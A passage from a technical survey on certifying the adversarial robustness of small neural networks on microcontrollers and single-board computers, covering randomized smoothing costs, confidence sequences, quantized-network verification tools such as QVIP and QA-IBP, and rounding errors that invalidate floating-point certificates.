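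Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, who proposed Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, also timed ordinary smoothing on two single-board computers. SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet are small networks designed for phones and similar devices, while ResNet-110 is a deeper network common in research. The last column shows each measured time divided by 100,000.

| Device | Network | Time for one certificate | Time per pass |
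|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 6.9 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 2.4 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 0.9 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 0.3 ms |

The paper reports using 100,000 samples for these timings but 10,000 for another experiment on the Raspberry Pi. If the Pi timings also used 10,000, each pass takes ten times as long as the table shows.

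The Jetson is also likely to use less energy, even though it draws more power. At 5 watts for the Pi and 10 for the Jetson, one SqueezeNet certificate takes about 3,500 joules on the Pi and 330 on the Jetson.

Based on the query rates from Huckelberry and colleagues in the opening section, the 100,000 passes of a small CIFAR-10 classifier for a single certificate would take roughly 6.8 hours on their slowest microcontroller board and one hour on their fastest. At an assumed 100 milliwatts, that is about 2,450 joules on the slowest board and 360 on the fastest. A common coin cell stores about 2,400 joules, so one certificate on the slowest board would use all of it.

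The next table shows the results a device can get in that time. The second column assumes that every vote agrees and that the error rate is 0.001. The third column gives the radius for the example network with σ = 0.25, if A gets its expected 93.2% of the votes.

| Samples | Largest possible radius | Example network | Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | Microcontroller, fastest to slowest board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
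| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.22 | 0.7 s | 4–24 s |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.33 | 7 s | 36 s–4 min |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.36 | 69 s | 6–41 min |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.37 | 11.5 min | 1–6.8 h |

The last tenfold increase in samples is a poor use of computation on a small device, because it adds only 0.01 to the radius in the example network. Researchers use 100,000 samples to find the largest radius for each test image, but a device usually only has to check whether an input is robust up to one fixed limit. If all votes agree, 40 samples are enough to certify a limit of σ, 301 for 2σ, and 5,114 for 3σ. A limit of 4σ takes about 218,000, which Cohen and colleagues round to 100,000. A developer can therefore save most of the computation by choosing a σ close to the required limit, provided the network is accurate under that much noise. Forty passes would take between 1.4 and 10 seconds on the microcontrollers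 above.

Smoothing is much more practical for small sensor models than for models that classify photographs. A network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and two outputs needs about 1,200 multiplications per pass. If each takes four clock cycles on a 100 MHz chip, a pass takes 0.05 milliseconds and 301 passes take about 15 milliseconds. Traffic detectors with a few dozen features also need little computation.

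For photographs, a Lipschitz certificate needs only one pass and may certify more images when the limit is small. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues report that ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 on a noise-trained ResNet-110 certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 limit of 0.12. The globally robust network from the previous section certified 78.1% at a slightly larger limit, 0.141. A smaller σ would narrow the gap, since 0.5 is a lot of noise for such a small limit. But at a limit of 1.0, where Lipschitz networks certify very little, smoothing certified 21.8%. Smoothing's extra computation is therefore easiest to justify when the attacker can make large ℓ2 changes.

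### Stopping early with confidence sequences

For many inputs, the device could stop sampling early, such as when the first few hundred votes are nearly unanimous. But if it recomputed the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stopped once the result was good enough, the total error rate would exceed α, because each check is another chance for a lucky run of votes to produce a false certificate. An input exactly on the threshold would eventually pass if the device kept sampling long enough.

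A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with probability 1 − α, so the device can stop sampling at any point. One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against the statement "p_A is too low to certify this input", at odds that are fair if p_A is exactly at the threshold. If the statement is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000. The device can therefore certify the input once the money has grown that much, with an error rate of at most 0.001.

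To certify a limit of σ, p_A must exceed 0.841. A gambler who bets everything on A at each vote multiplies the money by 1/0.841 = 1.19 whenever A wins, and has 1,000 times the starting amount after 40 votes for A in a row, the same number of votes as in the fixed-sample calculation. A single vote for another class would lose all the money, so practical methods bet smaller amounts. The device only has to store a few running numbers.

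Vaclav Voracek develops this approach in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). The table shows the average number of samples that his betting method and an earlier adaptive method need on CIFAR-10 to decide whether an input is robust at a given ℓ2 limit.

| ℓ2 limit | Earlier adaptive method | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
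| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

With 531 samples, SqueezeNet would take about 4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi instead of 11.5 minutes, and ShuffleNet would take a little over one second. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies similar sequences to the differences between class scores instead of to votes.

The proof still holds in full because the votes still come from the real base classifier and only the statistics change. However, the running time depends on the input, so an attacker can keep the device busy by submitting inputs with close votes. The device therefore needs a maximum number of samples, after which it abstains.

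### Carrying a certificate over to a modified network

A developer who certifies a network and then prunes or quantizes it has to certify it again. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reduce that work by measuring how often the two versions disagree. Suppose the old network assigns at least a share p_A of the noisy copies to A, and the new one disagrees with it on at most a share ζ. In the worst case, every disagreement takes a vote from A, so the new network's radius is at least

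σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ)

For example, with σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.95 and ζ = 0.009, the radius falls from 0.41 to 0.39. The error rates of the two estimates add up, so if each is 0.001, the certificate's error rate is at most 0.002.

Estimating ζ takes fewer samples than estimating p_A because a proportion near zero varies less from sample to sample. At 99% confidence and a target error of half a percentage point, the Clopper–Pearson method needs 216,900 samples if the true proportion is 0.5 but only 41,500 if it is 0.05. Ugare and colleagues bound ζ with 1,000 samples per image. For networks converted to 8-bit integers, their average bound was 0.009 for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The true disagreement may be much lower, since even with perfect agreement on 1,000 samples, the bound at 99% confidence would be about 0.005.

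The subtraction shrinks the radius most when the vote was almost unanimous. Lowering p_A from 0.9993 to 0.9903, for example, cuts the radius from 3.2σ to 2.3σ. For such images, the method does not use the old certificate and samples the new network directly. It stores the random seeds from the original run so that it can use the same noise for both networks without running the old one again. The method was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying the modified network from scratch.

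The certificate for the modified network is valid as long as the comparison uses the exact program that will ship. The savings on the workstation help a developer choose between ten quantized versions of a network, but the device still has to take a vote for every input.

### Smoothing with integer arithmetic

Gaussian noise normally requires floating-point numbers, which some small processors can't handle efficiently or at all. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with discrete Gaussian noise, which takes only whole-number values with bell-shaped probabilities. The method, IntRS, adds this noise to an integer image, runs an 8-bit network, counts votes, and looks up the inverse of the bell curve in a stored table. It returns the squared radius, so it doesn't need to compute a square root.

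The radius formula has the same form as before, with the discrete curve in place of Φ. It covers only attacks that change inputs by whole steps, which are the only attacks possible on a digital input. The proof assumes that the noise is the same in every direction, which is true of continuous Gaussian noise but only approximately true of discrete noise. At σ = 0.25, or about 64 steps on the 0–255 scale, the error should be negligible, but a strict certificate would include a bound on it.

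A simpler way to keep the original theorem is to add rounded Gaussian noise to whole-number inputs. Lin, Lou and colleagues avoid this noise partly because they consider the effect of rounding hard to calibrate, but for whole-number inputs, adding rounded noise gives the same result as adding ordinary noise and then rounding. The rounding can then count as the first step of the base classifier, because the theorem allows any base classifier. The same argument covers clipping, which a device needs when noise pushes a colour value below 0 or above 255. A microcontroller could therefore draw rounded Gaussian noise from a table and use the usual radius, if the table is precise enough.

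On a desktop processor, running a ResNet-20 on 100,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image took an average of 55.8 seconds with IntRS and 194.4 seconds in floating point. On larger photographs with 10,000 samples, the times were 29.5 and 159.9 seconds. IntRS was therefore 3.5 and 5.4 times as fast, while the paper's abstract gives "4× to 5×". Its certified accuracy was similar to the floating-point version's, but slightly lower in a few cases. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point network took over eight minutes per image.

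These times may not include generating the noise. Lin, Lou and colleagues say that generating discrete noise for a single batch of small images took more than three minutes, so for training they generated it in advance and reused it. At that speed, with 256 images per batch, noise for 100,000 samples would take about 20 hours, so the 55.8-second time must depend on stored noise or a much faster generator. Storing separate noise for 100,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 300 megabytes at one byte per value, far more than a microcontroller has, and reusing a small set raises the independence problem described above. Timings of integer smoothing should therefore include the random number generator as well as the network.

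### RRISE and the limits of conformal calibration

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) needs no noisy copies on the device. It trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from one clean input. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and only its final part is retrained to predict the vote shares that 10,000 noisy copies of each training image produce.

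The surrogate sometimes overestimates p_A, so they correct it with conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns past errors into a safety allowance. They take a set of inputs that the surrogate has not seen, measure by sampling how much it overestimates p_A on each, and choose an allowance δ that covers most of these errors. On the device, the radius is

σ·Φ⁻¹(q_A − δ)

where q_A is the surrogate's prediction for its leading class.

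On four image datasets, the share of images RRISE certified was 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points lower than with 10,000-sample smoothing. On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.26% of images and smoothing certified 70.88%. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so RRISE uses less computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, or around 200,000 when compared with adaptive sampling.

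These results use an error rate of 0.25, not 0.001, so for one input in four, the true p_A may be lower than the surrogate's corrected prediction. Park and colleagues gave the sampling methods the same error rate, which makes the comparison fair, but few people would accept that rate in a security product. They also test rates down to 0.01. A rate of 0.001 would require at least 999 calibration inputs, and with exactly 999, the allowance would have to equal the largest error among them, which could remove many certificates.

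The main problem is that the guarantee holds only for random inputs from the same source as the calibration set, and a lower error rate wouldn't solve it. Park and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest recalibrating when the inputs change, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. The surrogate is an ordinary network that runs once, so it can have adversarial examples of its own, and an attacker can search for one that gets both the wrong class and a high q_A. In ordinary smoothing, the sampling error is at most α for any input, including one an attacker has chosen, whereas with RRISE the corresponding error could be close to 100% on the inputs an attacker finds.

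RRISE's radius is therefore an estimate of robustness for natural inputs, not a certificate against attacks. It could still save computation safely if a device ran the surrogate first, skipped inputs that look impossible to certify, and took real votes on the others. A wrong prediction would waste time or cause an unnecessary abstention, but it couldn't create a false certificate.

### The 494-fold speed-up of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

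Laplace-Bridged Smoothing also avoids repeated passes through the network, and its reported savings are much larger than those of adaptive sampling. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9 for SqueezeNet on the Raspberry Pi, which is 494 times faster. ShuffleNet was 267 times faster on the same board. On the Jetson, the speed-up was 33 times for ResNet-110 and 28 times for SqueezeNet. The method works as follows:

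1. Run the network once, and compute how strongly each feature in the last hidden layer responds to each input value.
2. Assume that the features respond to noise in a straight line. The class scores then approximately follow a bell curve, which the method widens to allow for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
3. Replace that bell curve with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
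4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often A has the highest probability, and put the Clopper–Pearson bound into the usual radius formula.

The method is faster because drawing a list of ten numbers takes far less work than running a network. But the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that the real network assigns to A, and the fourth step instead bounds a share in the Dirichlet model. More draws tighten that bound but don't show how far the model is from the network.

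Lin, Mazumder and colleagues do prove a result about the approximation, but it covers only the third step. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, when the class scores vary little. The bound contains a constant they don't calculate, and they don't subtract any error from p_A. Even a divergence of 0.02 allows a share of 0.46 under the bell curve, too low for any certificate, to become 0.55 in the Dirichlet model, which is enough for one.

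The straight-line assumption in the second step is a bigger problem, because it is accurate for small changes and the noise is large. With σ = 0.5 and 3,072 colour values, a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about 28, which is about half of 55, the greatest possible distance between two images with colours from 0 to 1.

A network with one input shows how badly this can go wrong. Let its margin be

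m = 0.5 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.1)

At x = 0 both units are off, so the slope is zero and noise has no effect on the straight-line version. If the last layer's weights are certain, all 100,000 draws give the original class, and the method reports a radius of about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. In the real network, the decision changes when x moves more than 0.15 in either direction. Only 24% of noisy copies keep the original class, so the smoothed classifier returns the other class.

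The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that something similar happens in practice. For a ResNet-110 trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues report these certified accuracies:

| Method | Limit 0 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

At a limit of 0, an image counts as certified if the correct class gets a clear majority of the noisy votes. Ordinary smoothing, which counts those votes directly, certifies 8.4% of images. A limit of 1.0 requires at least 97.7% of the votes, yet 75.2% of images reportedly pass under the new method. If both rows use the same images, then for at least two thirds of the images, the new method puts the correct class's share of the votes at 97.7% or more, while direct counting could not establish even a majority. With 100,000 samples, the counting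 error is about half a percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

Training with noise also tests whether Laplace-Bridged Smoothing tracks the real network's votes. This training makes the votes more stable and raises ordinary smoothing's result at a limit of 0 from 8.4% to 63.4%, but Laplace-Bridged Smoothing does slightly worse after it. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues attribute this to a poorer fit of their approximation, but a method that tracked the real votes should have improved.

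The method doesn't certify its own surrogate either. The radius formula depends on averaging a fixed classifier over Gaussian noise, which is why Φ⁻¹(p_A) can't change faster than 1/σ. The surrogate's probability depends instead on the network's features and slopes at a single point, and nothing limits how fast those change.

The measured times are credible, but the radius is not a certificate. Anyone with the model can easily test this by running an ordinary attack on the base network, limited to the claimed radius. The method normally returns the class that the base network gives the clean image, so an attack that changes that class would prove the certificate false.

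## Certifying the quantized network that actually runs

Most of the proofs in the sections on verification, certified training and Lipschitz bounds concern a network that computes with real numbers. A microcontroller usually runs a different function, whose weights and intermediate values are 8-bit integers. Randomized smoothing avoids this mismatch because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including an integer one. The other neural-network methods need either a new proof about the integer program or a bound on how much the two functions' outputs can differ.

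### How a network becomes integers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, convert a real number u to an integer q with

q = clamp(round(2^F · u), lowest, highest)

F is the number of fractional bits, and the device treats the integer q as the number q/2^F. The scale is therefore 2^F, and neighbouring values are one step of 1/2^F apart. The clamp function clips any result outside the integer's range. In their example, a signed 4-bit format has two fractional bits, so its step is 0.25. The number 1.2345 becomes 4.938 after scaling and 5 after rounding, which stands for 1.25. The largest signed 4-bit integer is 7, so 3.1 is scaled and rounded to 12, then clipped to 7, which stands for 1.75. Rounding to the nearest value changes a number by at most half a step, but clipping can change it by any amount.

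A quantized layer computes its output in three stages:

1. It multiplies the integer inputs by the integer weights and adds the products and the bias in a wide register, usually one of 32 bits.
2. It divides the sum by a power of two and rounds the result.
3. It clips the result to a range that starts at 0. The lower limit does the work of ReLU.

The rounding rule in the second stage has to match the device's, because a proof under one rule does not cover a device that uses another. Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer, while Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, round down, so 2.75 becomes 3 under the first rule and 2 under the second. The microcontroller software that Costa and Pinto study uses a zero point, an integer that stands for the real number 0, and a verifier has to include that too.

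### Why the old proof can fail

At x = (1.0, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, the example network has a true minimum margin of 0.1. Rounding doesn't change its weights, which are whole numbers, but it does change the bias of 0.7 in the margin. The table shows the effect of rounding the parameters while keeping all other arithmetic exact.

| Fractional bits | Step | Bias | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
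| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.6875 | 0.0875 |
| No rounding | – | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With one fractional bit, the margin at x falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The decision at x stays the same, so an ordinary test would not detect the problem. But at (1.0, 0.8), which is within the limit, the margin is −0.1 and the decision changes, so the certificate for the real-valued network does not hold for this quantized version.

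The table also shows that more bits do not always make a network more robust. The version with no fractional bits is robust, the version with one is not, and the version with two is robust again. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found the same pattern in 2020 in networks quantized after training. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, adding bits can make a robust network lose its robustness or a non-robust one gain it. A developer who certifies the 6-bit version therefore can't assume that the 8-bit version is at least as robust.

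An old proof carries over to the quantized network if its lower bound on the margin exceeds the largest possible effect of rounding. In the example network, rounding moves the bias by at most half a step. The true minimum margin is 0.1, so it stays positive with three fractional bits, where half a step is 0.0625. CROWN proved a lower bound of only 0.05, so its proof carries over only with at least four bits, where half a step is about 0.031. To make this comparison, a developer needs the value of the bound as well as the verdict "robust".

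In larger networks, rounding error can quickly exceed such an allowance. If a unit has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and rounding changes every weight by 1/256 (half a step of 1/128), the unit's sum could change by up to about 3. With three sensor inputs, the largest change is about 0.012. A general rounding bound may therefore be enough for a small sensor network, but a network that classifies images usually needs a proof about the integer arithmetic itself.

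### PSPACE-hardness and 8-bit networks

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the property to check can use bit-vector logic, which combines numbers bit by bit. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. This suggests that verifying a quantized network is harder than verifying a real-valued one, which is NP-complete.

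The proof uses logic formulas such as "for every a there is a b such that…". The right b can depend on a, so a solution needs a truth table for b. With k "for every" variables, the table can have 2^k entries. Henzinger and colleagues pack each table into the bits of a single number, so one bit-wise operation checks every entry at once. The network's description stays short because it only has to give each number's length in bits.

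With 30 "for every" variables, each of these numbers would have about a billion bits, so the theorem has little bearing on 8-bit networks. With fixed-width numbers, running the network once is enough to check a proposed adversarial example, so the search for one is still in NP. Henzinger and colleagues note that bit-vector logic can express more than a robustness check needs. They also say that the 3-SAT argument for real-valued networks works for quantized ones, so the worst case is still NP-hard.

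Quantized networks are slower to verify in practice for a different reason. A ReLU has two linear pieces, which linear relaxation bounds well. An 8-bit unit is a step function with up to 256 levels. A few straight lines approximate it poorly, and an exact method may have to consider many levels instead of two cases.

### Bit-vector solvers

A bit-vector SMT solver represents every number as a row of bits and every operation as a logic circuit. It reproduces rounding and clipping exactly, so it can prove properties of the integer network itself. The first version of this approach, by Giacobbe and colleagues, took more than three hours on average for an 8-bit network.

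Henzinger and colleagues made certifying quantized networks much faster by first computing an interval for every unit. The intervals show which units can never reach 0 or the upper limit, so the solver can ignore those cases. They also show how many bits each intermediate number needs. The tool also reuses multiplications. For example, once it has 3·x, it gets 6·x by shifting the bits one place. Ignoring impossible cases helped most. The complete tool solved 318 of 391 problems on handwritten digits, while a version without that step solved only 88.

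Their test network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 52,650 parameters of 6 bits each, which take about 40 kilobytes. Zhang and colleagues list what appears to be the same network with only the first hidden layer. The attacker can change each pixel by a whole number of steps on the 0–255 scale. With one step, the tool solved all 99 digit problems. With four steps, it solved 54 of 97 digit problems and 18 of 44 clothing problems. The solved digit problems took a median of 5 seconds, but a few very slow ones raised the mean to 90.

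### QVIP and integer programming

Zhang and colleagues' tool, QVIP, expresses the network as an integer linear program. It assigns a binary variable to each possible output level of a unit and requires exactly one of the unit's variables to be 1. An 8-bit unit could need 256 variables, but it needs only nine if interval analysis shows that its output always lies between 12 and 20.

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with Henzinger and colleagues' tool on three 6-bit networks that classify digits. Each problem had a two-hour limit, and QVIP ran on 28 processor cores. The table shows the share of problems each tool solved, either by proving robustness or by finding an adversarial example.

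| Hidden units | Change per pixel | Bit-vector solver | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 step | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 steps | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 step | 83.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 steps | 0% | 87.9% |
| 64 and 32 | 1 step | 42% | 100% |
| 64 and 32 | 4 steps | 0% | 24.5% |

QVIP was about a hundred times as fast on the problems both tools solved, even with a single core. The largest network has 100 hidden units; the paper's claim that QVIP scales to 894 neurons also counts 784 pixels and 10 outputs. A second hidden layer of only 32 units made the problems much harder.

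The number of bits also makes a large difference, in an unexpected direction. The next table shows the share of problems QVIP solved for the network with 64 and 32 hidden units, and its average time per solved problem.

| Bits | 2 steps | 6 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100%, 277 s | 26%, 1,406 s | 75%, 1,252 s |
| 6 | 95.9%, 334 s | 4%, 3,658 s | 29.8%, 1,510 s |
| 8 | 100%, 0.3 s | 100%, 0.5 s | 100%, 44 s |
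| 10 | 100%, 0.6 s | 100%, 1.1 s | 100%, 346 s |

Zhang and colleagues found that problems are hardest when the limit on changes is close to the point where an image stops being robust. Far below that point a proof is easy, and far above it an adversarial example is easy to find. The 8-bit networks were robust to larger changes, so at a limit of six steps most of their images were probably still in the range where proofs are easy. That would explain why the 4-bit networks were not the easiest, even though their units have the fewest levels. The 8-bit result is encouraging for microcontrollers, where 8 bits is the usual format, but it comes from very small networks on simple images.

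QVIP's encoding is sound and complete, but its certificates also depend on Gurobi, a commercial solver that computes in floating point. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) warn in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the heuristics in such solvers may break soundness. The developer can check an adversarial example from QVIP by running the network on it, but has no equally quick check for a proof. For a few important inputs, it may be worth repeating the proof with a bit-vector solver, which adds no rounding of its own.

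### Interval bounds for integers

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) introduces QA-IBP, which applies interval bound propagation to the integer network and trains the network to keep the bounds tight. The method avoids constraint solvers.

Intervals suit integer networks because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If a sum lies between 2.3 and 5.8 before the device rounds down, the result lies between 2 and 5. The verifier applies the network's own rounding and clipping to both ends of the interval. The new interval still contains every possible value, so the verifier needs no separate allowance for rounding error.

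Clipping can even improve the bound. In the example network, interval propagation gives each hidden unit a range from 0 to 1.1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.4, which is too low to certify robustness. If the format clips hidden values at 0.5, the bound rises to 0 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2. This is positive, so interval propagation, the simplest method available, certifies the clipped network. The margin at x stays at 0.7 because both hidden units equal 0.5 there.

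Training is harder because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which leaves gradient descent with no direction to follow. QA-IBP therefore rounds values when it computes the bounds but ignores the rounding when it computes gradients, a common method called the straight-through estimator. Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit convolutional networks with five to seven layers for 5 million training steps, during which they raised the perturbation limit from zero to four intensity steps per pixel.

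| Data | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 step | Certified, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, medium weight decay | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The digit result is excellent. Lechner and colleagues compare it with 53% for the bit-vector tool at four steps, but the gap mainly reflects training. The 53% comes from a different network that was not trained for tight bounds, and the tool timed out on many of its problems.

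On CIFAR-10 the method fails. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training. Strong weight decay makes the network too simple to classify photographs well, but when the decay is weak enough for the network to learn the task, it gets no certificates. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to clipping. Wide intervals reach the limits of the integer range even where the actual values don't. Beyond those limits the gradient is zero, so training can no longer narrow the intervals. They suggest letting the integer range adapt to the intervals.

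QA-IBP also includes a complete verifier that runs on a graphics processor. If the interval bounds can't prove robustness and an attack finds no counterexample, the verifier halves the widest input range and checks both halves. It will eventually finish because integer inputs have finitely many values, but a single image could take impractically long. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, splitting reduced the share of undecided digit images at four steps only from 3.51% to 3.47%, and the share of undecided clothing images from 19.23% to 18.51%.

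Nearly all the certificates thus come from a single interval calculation. A microcontroller with enough memory for the bounds could run this calculation on live inputs, using the same integer operations as the network.

### Running every possible input

When a quantized network has only a few inputs, the developer may be able to run every possible input instead of using a verifier. Three 8-bit sensor readings have 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations. The small sensor network in the section on smoothing takes 0.05 milliseconds per pass, so the chip could run every combination in 14 minutes. The resulting list of decisions gives the exact robustness of every input at every limit.

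This test covers the compiled program on the actual processor, including any mistakes in the conversion, the software library or the compiler. Verifiers that work from a description of the network can't detect these mistakes. A bounded model checker, which translates C code into a formula for an SMT solver, can also account for overflow and other errors in the C code. But it has to solve problems at least as hard as those above, and it still assumes the compiler is correct.

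The device can also certify live inputs this way. For the machine monitor, ε = 0.04 in ℓ∞ allows each reading to move by up to ten of its 255 steps. That gives 21³ = 9,261 neighbouring inputs, which take about half a second to run. If the class is the same for all of them, the decision is robust. A developer who has already run every input could instead store one bit per input, which takes 2 megabytes.

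The approach is too slow for networks with more than a few inputs. Adding a fourth sensor would raise the time for a complete run on the chip from 14 minutes to 60 hours. A network that takes the last 20 readings from each of three sensors has 60 inputs, which is far too many for a complete run.

### False certificates in floating point

Single-board computers can run networks in floating point, which rounds much more finely than 8-bit integers but can still invalidate a proof. Murray demonstrated this with Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier, which assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic. A Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how fast the margin changes, but the overestimate is not guaranteed to cover rounding errors.

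Murray's search starts from a test image and finds a nearby image in another class. It then moves along the line between them to the decision boundary, where rounding alone can change the class, and back to the farthest point that the certifier still accepts at a limit large enough to reach the boundary. This yields a certified input and a second input, within the certified limit, that the running network classifies differently.

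Murray's search found false certificates for all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, these occurred at limits far too small to matter in practice, but in the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16, he found some at limits large enough to be meaningful. He chose the inputs to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often an ordinary image gets a false certificate.

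His corrected certifier subtracts an allowance for rounding and requires

margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it at any other input within ε. In the example network at ε = 0.3, the margin is 0.7 and L·ε is 0.6, so E₁ + E₂ must be less than 0.1. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the search. It also checks that no intermediate value can grow too large for the format.

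The next table shows the effect of this allowance in float32. The first two percentages count all certified test images, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

| Data | ε (ℓ2) | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with allowance | Average rise in required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
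| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The check takes about a millisecond on a workstation, so there is little reason to ignore rounding for digits and clothing. The photographs lose more than half their certificates because they have more inputs, and the worst-case error grows with every product the network adds.

For offline certification, Murray can reduce E₁ by running each test image in both float32 and the more precise float64 and measuring the difference, instead of assuming the worst case. With this method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 25.57%, compared with 35.95% when the certifier ignores rounding. The method doesn't reduce E₂, because it is impossible to run all the neighbouring inputs.

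In float16, the corrected certifier accepts none of the test images, even with the extra measurement, and bfloat16 is too coarse for the theory to apply. The method therefore can't repair the formats with the most serious false certificates. Switching a network to float16 to speed it up on a Jetson may invalidate its float32 certificates.

Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The certifier itself, about 2,000 lines of Python, has no such proof. He compared the output of the part that ignores rounding with that of the verified certifier, and he inspected the rest by hand.

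### Order of operations and fixed-point arithmetic

Floating-point results also depend on the order of operations. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 − 100 gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100. The same numbers in the order 100 − 100 + 0.4 give 0.4. Software libraries use different orders for speed, and a graphics processor may change the order from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues deliberately exploited these differences by building networks that work normally with some orders and precisions but misclassify most inputs with others. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least some of these networks. Several of the verifiers already account for rounding, but only to bound the real-valued result, not the result on a particular device. The attack matters most to a buyer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier, since an unmanipulated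 network is unlikely to change this dramatically.

They also prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the device. Matching these is realistic on a single-core microcontroller that always runs the same compiled program, but much harder on a graphics processor, where the verifier would have to cover every order that might occur.

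Integer arithmetic avoids most of this problem. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the sum fits in the register. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit register can hold a sum of about 131,000 products, far more than a layer on a microcontroller needs. Rounding happens only at known points in each layer, and each rounding changes the value by at most one step. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic with bounded rounding error as a way to get proofs that hold in practice.

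An integer network is also a single, fully specified function, so a workstation can reproduce the device's results bit for bit. Its quantization steps are coarse, so a general error bound may be too large to be useful, as the unit with 784 inputs showed. A verifier that models the integers directly doesn't need such a bound, which is why QA-IBP can certify 8-bit networks even though Murray's method certifies nothing in float16, the more precise format.

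### Does quantization protect a network?

Some studies suggest that quantization itself defends a network against adversarial examples. Costa and Pinto found that 8-bit networks were generally more robust than 16-bit ones, which were more robust than float32 networks. Rounding can erase a small change to an intermediate value, but it can also enlarge a bigger one. If the step is 0.1 and the original value is 0, a change of 0.04 disappears, while a change of 0.06 becomes 0.1. Costa and Pinto also found that quantization can amplify larger perturbations.

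Huckelberry and colleagues compare their attack results with those of Costa and Pinto. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a small CIFAR-10 network lost under each attack.

| Attack | What it uses | 8-bit | Float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Class scores | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack (ℓ∞) | Class scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary Attack | Predicted class only | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | Predicted class only | 74.5 | 77.3 |
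| Projected gradient descent | A trained copy of the network | 47.3 | 44.6 |

Quantization mostly disabled the attacks in the first two rows but left the adversarial examples in place. Both attacks rely on small differences in the network's scores, and rounding removes many of these, so the 8-bit network looks almost immune. The other attacks don't need the scores and do about as much damage to the 8-bit network as to the float32 one.

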